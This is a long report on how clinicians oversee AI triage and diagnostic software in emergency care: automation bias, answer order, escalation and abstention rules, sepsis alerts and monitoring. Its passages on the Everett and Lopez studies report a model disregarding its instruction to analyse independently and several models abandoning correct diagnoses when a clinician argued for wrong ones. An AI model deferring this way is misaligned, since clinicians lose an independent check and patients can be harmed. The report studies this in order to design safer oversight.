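The experiments on wrong advice may overstate the harm to expect in emergency work in some ways and understate it in others. The advice was wrong in three of six cases in the trial by Qazi and colleagues and in 11 of 21 in the nurses' pilot, far more often than it should be in any program a hospital would buy. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each one might be harder to catch, because a nurse who has seen a program succeed hundreds of times has little reason to expect a failure. The physicians in Pakistan also had more than 12 minutes for each case, far longer than a triage nurse, who may also be interrupted.

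A nurse at the desk can check the advice against the patient in front of her, and she knows that a mistake could hurt someone. Real decisions also aren't limited to accepting or rejecting advice outright. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or waited before acting.

None of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure. In the nurses' pilot, participants accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations in the half with a limit of 45 seconds per case and 49.5% in the half without one. The two halves used different cases, so the similar rates do not show that the limit had no effect. Consultations in the Spanish experiment lasted about six minutes, which is closer to the pace of triage. Recent workload had no significant influence on how much the assistant helped, but with only 13 doctors,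 the experiment could have detected only a very large influence.

The percentages from these experiments should therefore not be used to predict results at a triage desk. The underlying weakness probably exists there too, because it appeared in radiologists, physicians and nurses, with both images and text, and among people who were free to ignore the advice.

Live studies have so far done little to measure how often clinicians catch a program's errors. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that eight of 20 studies had evaluated a tool in live or prospective use, most of them at a single centre. Researchers cannot ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, and when 99 of 100 outputs are appropriate, as with SHAKED, reviewers have almost no errors to catch. A hospital that wanted to know the rate for its own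 department would have to follow patients long enough to identify those the program had rated wrongly, then count how often the nurse had overruled it.

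## Designing the clinician's review

A nurse's review of a program's advice can change a patient's triage level only when she and the program would have chosen different levels. Whether the review helps depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong, and on how well she chooses between their answers.

Suppose that a nurse working alone would give the right level to 80 of 100 patients, and the software to 85. Both are right about 71 patients and both are wrong about six. The software alone is right about 14, and the nurse alone is right about nine. She now sees the software's recommendation after making up her own mind. If she accepts it for 70% of the 14 patients she had wrong, she gains 9.8 correct levels. If she also accepts it for 40% of the nine she had right, she loses 3.6. The number of correct levels is then

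80 + (0.70 × 14) − (0.40 × 9) = 86.2,

which beats both the nurse and the software. If she accepts 70% of the harmful advice as well as 70% of the helpful advice, the total is 80 + 9.8 − 6.3 = 83.5. She still does better than she would alone, but the hospital would have done better to let the software decide.

The clinician outperforms the software only if she saves more patients by rejecting harmful advice than she loses by rejecting helpful advice. If she accepts 70% of the helpful recommendations, she rejects 4.2 of them, so she can accept at most about 53% of the harmful ones.

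Better software makes this harder. A new version might be right about 96 patients, including 18 whom the nurse gets wrong, while she alone is right about two. If she still accepted 70% of the helpful advice and 40% of the harmful advice, she would finish with 91.8 correct, about four fewer than the software. Even if she rejected all the harmful advice, she would have to accept 89% of the helpful advice to match the software. This is the main objection to the clinician's veto, although the calculation counts every error equally. If she mainly corrected under-triage, her veto could be worth keeping even with a lower total.

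*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports real figures close to those in the example. At six New York emergency departments, 574 triage nurses predicted whether the hospital would admit each patient. They were right for 81.6% of 46,912 visits, and a risk model was right for 85.4%. At a higher threshold the model reached 86.7%, and adding the nurse's prediction lowered this to 86.2%.

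The nurses may have had more to contribute than this suggests. The model's inputs already included the triage notes and the ESI level, so it had much of their judgment before they voted. The combined system predicted admission only when more than half the votes supported it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, the nurse could not add a patient the model had missed. The nurses also did not see the model's predictions, so nobody tested whether they could tell when to follow the model.

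### Who answers first

Kempt and Nagel want software to respond only after the clinician has committed to an answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up to analyse each case independently. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, then kept or revised them. The system also produced a table of the diagnoses, showing who had proposed each one and what supported or contradicted it.

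| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own first answers | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the advice | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the advice first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9% better, which was significant.

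This seems to favour showing the advice first, but the model performed much better than the physicians did unaided, so relying on it would raise scores in either order. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial cannot show which order is better for catching them.

The physicians who answered first also influenced the model. It was instructed to ignore their answers until it had finished its own analysis, but it often failed to. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. When the model had received the physician's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its supposedly independent list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. Physicians who answered first therefore got a less independent second opinion.

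*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published cases. When the models received reasoning from a simulated clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the share of their lists that included the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points without extended reasoning (from 75.5% to 65.1%), but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected.

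Arguing with a model afterwards is a poor way to find out who is right. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they changed their answer just 27% of the time or so.

Both problems go away if the clinician and the software each produce an answer without access to the other's. This is easy to arrange at triage. The nurse enters a level, the software calculates its own without using hers, and the screen then shows both. She has to choose a level anyway, so the extra work is small. The New York model would not qualify, because it uses the nurse's level as an input. The extra work is greater for diagnosis. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 for the other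 group. Their average was 723 seconds once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

### What the reviewer sees

Clinicians need a way to check a recommendation, and the usual proposal is to show them the reasoning behind it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some radiologists had no help, and the others had GPT-4's advice in one of three forms. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

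Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% when it came with hardly any. Some of the benefit of reasoning came from the model's greater accuracy, since it was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured reasoning, but there was no significant advantage in the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong.

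Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, adopting its first entry 63% to 80% of the time when that entry was wrong. Physicians often work with such lists, and o1 produced them in the Boston study, so a hospital should not assume that listing alternatives makes a clinician more critical of the first one.

The reasoning texts averaged 189 words, which would take a triage nurse most of a minute to read. A more practical display might list the measurements the software used and any that were missing. If the software recommended level 3 for the 57-year-old with the cough and the display showed that the breathing rate was missing, the nurse would know at once to check it.

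Software can also show physicians how far to trust a particular recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tested a statement of the model's accuracy together with a traffic-light rating of its advice by three other models. The two cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points, a useful gain but smaller than the 14 points by which planted errors had lowered scores in the earlier trial in Pakistan. Only the traffic light can show physicians which recommendations need care, though the accuracy statement can make them more careful in general.

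The three rating models behind the traffic light may share the errors they are supposed to catch, as the models in Srirag and colleagues' triage tests tended to. Suppose the software is wrong about 15 of 100 patients and the rating models make the same mistake on ten of those. The nurse would get a warning for at most five of the errors and a green light for the other ten, which could leave her less watchful than if she had no rating. A different kind of check would be safer, such as a fixed rule that turned the light amber whenever a vital sign was beyond its ESI limit, regardless of the language models' ratings.

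Running the same model repeatedly is another way to measure its uncertainty. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter reduced the share of the simulated clinician's potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from an average of 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the useful suggestions. It cannot remove errors that a model makes in most runs, which may be why a majority vote did not help in Srirag and colleagues' triage tests.

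Clinicians can also tell the software when they are unsure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 67.3% of its lists when given misleading reasoning, and in 73.0% when that reasoning began with a statement that the clinician was not confident in it. The statement also restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost, but neither it nor the other prompts that Lopez and colleagues tried reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

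### How much time, and whose

Few departments would have time for a second look at every patient. In the 100-patient example, the nurse and the software disagree about at least 23 patients, and as many as 29 if they make different mistakes on the six they both get wrong. Spending two extra minutes on each disagreement would take 46 to 58 minutes per 100 patients, compared with 200 minutes for everyone. But nobody would recheck the patients for whom both make the same mistake. The four zones that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose are another way to decide where to spend the time.

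Software can save more time by alerting clinicians only when it detects a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) reports on AI Consult, an LLM-based tool used in a network of clinics in Nairobi, which interrupts only if it identifies a possible error after the clinician has acted. Independent physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These were primary care patients, and the clinics had to actively encourage staff to use it. But the result comes from live care, and clinicians still make their first judgment without the tool's influence.

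The triage nurse is usually the best reviewer because she is with the patient. For a patient at home, a physician could review remotely. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this with AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but withholds individual advice until a primary care physician has authorised it. In simulated consultations, the supervising physicians strongly preferred AMIE's work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians, who all worked under the same restriction.

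Such a rule would turn a chatbot's advice to stay at home into a recommendation that a clinician must approve. But the clinician would depend on what the system had asked. If it never asked the woman with the headache how suddenly the pain began, the transcript might look reassuring. A patient with chest pain also cannot wait for a clinician to work through a queue of transcripts.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

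The risk model TriageGO shows how a review works in practice. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied its introduction at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States between 2021 and 2023, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits. Levin and colleagues, whose economic study uses the same data, and the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) describe the process:

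1. From the usual triage information, the program estimates the patient's risks with a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. Each hospital has its own version, fitted to its own patients.
2. The screen shows the nurse the recommended ESI level and the reasons for it.
3. She indicates whether she agrees and assigns her own level, which may differ.

After the launch, nurses identified more of the patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care, even though the share of visits they placed at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. Greater caution would have raised that share, so the nurses seem to have become better at recognizing which patients were seriously ill.

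High-urgency patients also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million, or by $0.9 million under a different way of counting costs. Managers who stand to gain from faster triage may be reluctant to give nurses more time for review.

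The study had no randomised comparison group. The periods before and after each launch fell in opposite halves of the year, so seasonal illness or the course of the pandemic could explain some of the change. All three departments belong to one health system. Taylor and colleagues did not establish whether patients were healthier in the long run.

In Taylor and colleagues' study, nurses who agreed with the program most often generally outperformed it, while those who agreed least did worse than the program alone. A nurse who always agreed would have matched the program exactly, so the high-agreement group must have improved on the program overall when they disagreed with it, as a useful review should. Taylor and colleagues caution that these may simply have been better nurses, able to judge when the program was right. Since all the nurses saw the recommendation before assigning a level, nobody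 knows what they would have chosen without it.

### Recording whether review works

To study how nurses use the software's advice, a hospital can record the nurse's first judgment, the advice and the final decision for each patient. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases where the nurse and the software first disagree, based on which was right and whether the nurse changed their mind. The hospital can sort its disagreements into these outcomes once someone has established the correct triage level. When the first judgment and the advice match, the hospital cannot tell from the record whether the nurse relied on the advice.

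*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise distinguishes measures of this kind from surveys of trust and overall acceptance rates.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of this kind. Twenty-two endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, with and without AI. The table compares their results with the first version of the nurse example.

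| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Nurse example (100 patients) | Endoscopists (1,034 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed to right | 9.8 | 86 |
| Wrong | Right | Still wrong | 4.2 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | Still right | 5.4 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | 3.6 | 20 |

The endoscopists accepted 36% of the helpful advice (86 of 240) and 29% of the harmful advice (20 of 70). They were right in 69% of decisions without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%. Their main problem was refusing good advice. Rejecting all 20 of the harmful suggestions they accepted would have raised their accuracy to only 76%. A hospital with these results would gain little from more warnings about automation bias. Some of the changes had nothing to do with the advice. In 11 decisions, an endoscopist abandoned a correct answer that matched the AI's.

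Recording a first judgment at triage is feasible, since the New York nurses entered their predictions for 87% of eligible visits. Establishing the right triage level afterwards takes more work, and the reviewers should preferably not know which level came from the software. If harmful advice affects nine patients in 100, as in the example, a department would need to review about 1,000 visits to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often nurses accept it. Missed emergencies are rarer, so a similar estimate for them would require many more visits.

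Nurses might also rush their first answer if they know the software will give its own a moment later. The hospital can check for this by comparing the accuracy of first answers with the accuracy of the levels nurses assigned before they had the software. If the extra entry proves impractical, the hospital could instead hide the recommendation for a random sample of patients, as the Copenhagen researchers did with their alerts. That would show whether the advice improves nurses' decisions overall, but not which advice they wrongly accept or refuse. Either way, the hospital would need to repeat the measurement after each major update, because a nurse who improves on software that is right about 85 patients in 100 may make worse decisions than software that is right about 96.

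## Rules for escalation, abstention and downgrading

A nurse cannot always check the software's output as soon as it appears, so a hospital has to decide beforehand what the software may do without her. The table sets out five rules. The deadlines are suggestions for a hospital to adapt, and the last column shows how close each rule has come to being tested on patients.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | How it fails | Use with patients |
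|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning signs always escalate | A listed sign, such as a seizure | Triage nurse, then a physician | At once | The sign is not on the list, or nobody recorded it | In use on an Indian messaging service, with no outcome data yet |
| Software may raise urgency but not lower it | The software's level is more urgent than the nurse's | Triage nurse | Before the patient returns to the waiting room | False alarms fill the urgent queue | One-way sepsis alerts in two US emergency departments |
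| Software abstains | Missing or unusual data | Triage nurse | Level without advice at once, missing measurements within 15 minutes | Staff take silence to mean low risk | Part of the same sepsis alerts, but not tested separately |
| A second clinician settles disagreements | The nurse and the software choose different levels | Senior nurse or physician | 10 minutes | Nobody is free to come | Only as a way of scoring a Saudi study |
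| Waiting patients get a new assessment | The wait passes the limit for the patient's level | A named waiting-room nurse | When the limit expires | The list of overdue patients grows and nobody works through it | Proposed after a simulation |

Research on patient care is scarce throughout this area. The systematic review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* included only six studies.

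### Fixed warning signs

Some findings should send a patient to a clinician whatever the software estimates. If the finding is a measurement, such as a very low oxygen level, this rule needs no AI. The rule is harder to apply when the finding comes from the patient's own words.

Noora Health, a non-profit, runs a WhatsApp service in India whose staff answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service identifies emergencies. An LLM translates each message into English and picks out symptoms from a list of 184 written by clinicians, along with facts such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules, initially 231, then determine whether the message is flagged. A seizure always counts as an emergency, but burning urination in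 pregnancy counts only if the woman also has a fever. Nurses can overrule the flag, and the system never replies to patients itself.

The researchers tested the system on 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies. By their published rates, it caught 119 emergencies and raised about 73 false alarms. The previous version, in which an LLM decided from a simple list of danger signs, caught 83 and raised about 44. The improvement came from writing the rules down, not from taking the decision away from the LLM. An LLM that applied the same rules itself caught 123 emergencies and raised about 87 false alarms.

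Fixed rules let staff find the cause of a mistake. One pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure was 167. The LLM correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, so the system did not flag her. Another woman had passed her due date, and no rule covered that. Clinicians can correct errors like these themselves, and they have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026. In a third case, the LLM misread a question about an unborn baby's lungs as breathlessness in the mother, which was an error for the engineers to fix.

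The system still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies, so a message that triggers no rule may come from someone in danger. A list of warning signs can therefore justify raising a patient's priority, but not telling anyone to wait.

In live use the system has flagged 28,535 of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of these flags as false alarms, whereas 38% of flags were false on the test messages, where clinicians set the correct answers. The mix of messages may differ, but busy nurses may also let doubtful flags stand. Nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before, but they can only report the misses they notice. Jagga and colleagues plan to check the nurses' corrections and to measure patients' outcomes in a randomised trial.

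*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) proposes a stricter design for patients who have left hospital. Hard-coded rules would send patients who report signs such as chest pain or severe bleeding straight to a clinician, without relying on an LLM to interpret the message. This avoids misinterpretation by the LLM, but the rules can miss a sign if nobody anticipated the patient's wording. Noora's clinicians have already listed 745 ways of describing 184 symptoms, including "jhatkay" for a seizure.

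Automatic escalation at triage should require more extreme vital signs than the ESI's own limits. Step D lets the nurse decide whether to escalate a patient whose vital signs pass those limits, and an automatic rule at the same limits would remove that discretion.

### Letting either one escalate

Under the "either may escalate" rule, a patient becomes urgent if either the nurse or the software classifies them as urgent, and only a clinician can reverse that classification. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive, 300 of them critically ill. The nurse has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, so she misses 60 critical patients and raises 1,455 false alarms. The software flags patients more readily, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

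If the software's errors are independent of the nurse's, it misses 15% of the 60 patients she missed, so nine are still missed. It also flags 20% of the 8,245 patients she rightly left at a lower level, which adds 1,649 false alarms, for a total of 3,104.

It is optimistic to assume that the nurse's and the software's errors are independent, because a vague complaint or a misleading label can cause both to miss the same patient. If the software misses 60% of the patients the nurse misses, 36 patients remain undetected.

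| Who can make a patient urgent | Critical patients missed, independent errors | Critical patients missed, 60% of the nurse's misses shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 60 | 60 | 1,455 |
| Software alone | 45 | 45 | 1,940 |
| Either one | 9 | 36 | 3,104 |
| Only both together | 96 | 69 | 291 |

With independent errors, the rule produces about 32 extra false alarms for each extra critical patient found (1,649 divided by 51). With shared misses, it finds only 24 extra patients, with about 69 extra false alarms for each. Moving up the same number of patients at random would find about 12. But the rule is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than the extra false alarms raised to prevent it, and in the crowded department described earlier, a miss could count for at most 24 false alarms. There would be fewer extra false alarms per patient found if the nurse and the software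 tended to raise false alarms about the same patients, but these figures assume they do so only by coincidence.

If errors are independent, software that may lower the nurse's urgency level but not raise it would remove 1,164 false alarms and add 36 misses (last row of the table), again a ratio of about 32 to one. A hospital that considers a miss worse than 32 false alarms should therefore let the software raise urgency but not lower it, and one that considers a miss less serious than that should do the opposite.

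If the nurse has also missed most of the patients the software misses, letting the software lower her ratings would add only nine misses, or one for every 129 false alarms removed. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the software should then be allowed to both raise and lower ratings, and "software alone" is the best row in the table. The one-way rule is therefore not always the safest choice, but it is a sensible default for a hospital that does not know how much the nurse's and the software's errors overlap.

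It also does nothing about over-triage, by far the most common error in the Californian hospitals. A hospital could address that by letting the software suggest a lower level, as TriageGO does, and requiring a nurse to examine the patient before agreeing.

Automatic escalation also conflicts with the strict form of the thesis that AI should advise and clinicians decide, since software that moves a patient to a more urgent level by itself is making the decision. Making the move provisional largely resolves this. The patient gets the more urgent level at once, and a clinician then confirms or reverses it.

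The closest real test of a one-way alert comes from two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER is a model that estimates whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can alert a nurse, who decides whether to call the physician, but it never classifies a patient as able to wait. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. For about 55% of alerts, the nurse replied that she would notify the physician immediately.

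During the five months with the alert, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model predicted 11.4% without it, so Boussina and colleagues report a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. But the death rate before the alert was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients who set off an alert but did not have sepsis, such as harm from unnecessary antibiotics.

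### The burden of alerts

In the worked example, the either-may-escalate rule doubles the urgent queue from 1,695 patients to 3,395. At that rate, a department with 200 visits a day would have 34 more urgent patients. It could hardly give them all a bed, but a two-minute recheck of each would take a little over an hour of a nurse's time. The effect of alerts on a department depends on what staff have to do in response.

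In a 2021 validation, University of Michigan researchers found that most alerts from the original sepsis model made by Epic, a hospital record systems company, were false. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said their results differed from Epic's because the two defined sepsis differently, and criticised Epic's reliance on billing codes.

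Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital encounters across four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed in the next 12 hours.

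A hospital can silence repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make any of them more accurate. Silencing repeats also makes the response to the first alert more important. At the four sites, the typical sepsis patient met the criteria four to nine hours after arrival, so a nurse who dismissed the first alert might not get another in time.

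By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### When the software should give no answer

COMPOSER compares each new patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither group closely enough, perhaps because many measurements are missing, it abstains, labeling the case "indeterminate" and showing no risk score.

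Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, used past records from two health systems to test a model that can decline to give a score. It gave no score for about 20% of the time periods from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. It raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. But the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat a patient with no score differently from one with a low score. Without a rule, a nurse sees no alert in either case and may assume that both patients are safe. The software should therefore report that it has no score and list the missing measurements so that the nurse can take them.

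Abstention is also most likely when a patient has just arrived, which is when triage takes place. In the first hour, Epic's new model gives no usable score until a blood count is available. Depending on the site, 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so the nurse had to manage without the model and Wong and colleagues had to leave these patients out.

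Some systems abstain when their confidence is low. In *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a model that checks whether the measurements and clinical notes are reliable and consistent, calculates a confidence score, and defers the case if the score is below a threshold. They have tested it only on past records. LLMs' confidence is unreliable, and they also seem poor at judging when to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions and asked people whether a model should decline to answer. The model declined in only 13% of the cases where people thought it should.

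Another option is to pass an uncertain case to a second model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version of COMPOSER in which an LLM checks borderline cases for 19 conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. This may save clinicians' time, but a case that both models misjudge will not reach a clinician.

A model's confidence is no help in deciding when to abstain if the software is broken. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an unfinished program for judging the urgency of messages in Kinyarwanda, which no patient has used. When someone left out the file that converts text into model input, the program started normally and returned plausible probabilities for messages it could not process. A hospital should therefore base abstention partly on checks outside the model, such as whether the vital signs are present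 and whether the software still gives the right answer to a few known cases.

### A second clinician and a time limit

In the worked example, the nurse and the software disagree about 2,900 of the 10,000 patients. A department could not call a second clinician for all of them, but it could limit the rule to the 1,700 for whom the software chose the more urgent level. For the other 1,200, the nurse's more urgent level would stand.

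Suppose a senior nurse rechecks the 1,700 patients, confirms 46 of the 51 critical patients among them, and dismisses two-thirds of the false alarms. If errors are independent, the department would then miss 14 critical patients and raise about 2,005 false alarms. That is roughly 12 extra false alarms for each extra critical patient found, compared with 32 when the software's escalations go unchecked. The second clinician mainly helps by keeping the number of false alarms manageable. If no second clinician comes within ten minutes, the more urgent level should stand, since otherwise the patient would bear the risk created by the staff shortage.

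*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study in Riyadh, suggests how to keep the second opinion independent. An emergency physician triaged patients as usual, and a research assistant entered the same information into ChatGPT. When the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, the consultant on duty judged the case without seeing either answer. The researchers used the consultant's judgment to score both, but did not test whether the procedure made patients safer.

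Unlike the measures above, a time limit can help when the nurse and the software agree on a level that is too low, because it applies to everyone who is waiting. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of outpatient queues, recommends that a senior nurse confirm every critical or high rating, and that the system flag patients who wait longer than a limit set for their condition. Confirming the urgent ratings will mostly catch false alarms, because under-triaged patients are further down the queue. In the simulation, an LLM under-triaged 24.6% of 248 patients, mainly from medium to low. The researchers considered most of these ratings defensible, but only the time limit would bring any dangerous ones back to a nurse's attention.

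A hospital that uses the ESI would have to choose its own time limits. When a limit expires, the nurse should measure the vital signs again, because recalculating from the old readings adds no new information. Patients can also prompt a reassessment, and Zhu and colleagues point out that waiting patients need to know which worsening symptoms to report.

### A physician watching every conversation

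A stricter safeguard is to have a physician watch the software live and stop it if necessary. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used this safeguard with Google's interviewing system, AMIE, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which Google's parent company funded. One hundred adults at a Boston primary care clinic talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told them directly which diagnoses were possible, unlike the version that withheld its advice until a physician approved it.

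A physician watched each conversation over a shared screen and could stop it if there was a risk that patients would harm themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation.

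The study shows that patients will complete such an interview and that it can go smoothly for routine complaints when a physician is watching. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The researchers also switched to a faster model halfway through, and with only 50 conversations per model, the rate for either one could be as high as about 6%.

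The study cannot show whether AMIE recognises emergencies, because clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. They acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send an unstable patient to emergency care in real use "remains unstudied". Even in this low-risk group, two of the supervisors' three remarks concerned possible emergencies, which is a reason to test that ability before relying on it.

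Live supervision also takes a physician's full attention for each patient, so it suits a trial better than a busy service. Brodeur and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement at the company Alan, where a physician must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That may be quick enough for a rash but is too slow for a possible heart attack. Clinicians also don't always get to read the AI's results in time. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's interview before seeing the patient.

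### Trial running and monitoring

Before any of these rules takes effect, a hospital can run the software silently, on real patients but without showing the output to anyone treating them. Because the output can't influence the nurses' decisions, the hospital can measure how often the software would have caught the patients they missed. The worked example depends heavily on this rate. A silent run of 10,000 visits would include about 60 patients the nurses missed, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12 percentage points. The hospital would also learn how many alerts to expect, but not how nurses would respond to them.

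Local validation matters because the same product behaves differently in different places. After the University of Michigan and Emory in Atlanta had each adapted Epic's new model to their own patients, it needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch 60% of sepsis cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic told Vaidya that its current model allows local customisation and that the company already advises customers to validate locally.

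The hospital should decide what counts as an emergency before it looks at the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's accuracy and advance warning varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Risk estimates also often become inaccurate when a model is used on new patients. ReachMD's *AI Driven Triage in Pediatric Emergency Departments* (2026) summarises a review in which calibration held up in only two of eight studies that tested this.

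After the software goes live, the hospital needs to look for missed cases among patients whom nobody flagged. It could review everyone who was first assigned level 3, 4 or 5 and then needed intensive care or a lifesaving treatment, along with patients who went home and came back seriously ill. Counting nurses' corrections is easier but would miss every patient whom the nurse and the software both misjudged.

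Each update needs a new check on a fixed set of local cases, including past misses. The check must count both critical cases missed and less serious cases labelled critical. Bayizere's original safety test measured only how many critical cases the program recognised, and a version that labelled almost every urgent case critical passed it. The cases must also differ in substance. One of Bayizere's test sets had 17,942 entries, all built from nine sentences. Even fixed rules need this check. Noora's clinicians can add a rule without testing the LLM again, but a badly worded rule could still set off hundreds of false alarms, and running it on old messages first would take little effort.

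The AMIE researchers set their stopping criteria in advance and paused after ten patients to review every conversation. A hospital can similarly write down its grounds for withdrawing the software before the launch, for example:

- An audit finds more missed critical patients than before the software arrived.
- Staff cannot answer the alerts within the deadline.
- The software starts to abstain much more often. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking this rate weekly or monthly as a trigger for reviewing the model.
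- The developer changes the model before the hospital has rechecked it.

The senior nurse on duty should be able to switch the software off without waiting for a committee. This is harder when a hospital has come to depend on the tool, as can happen. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.
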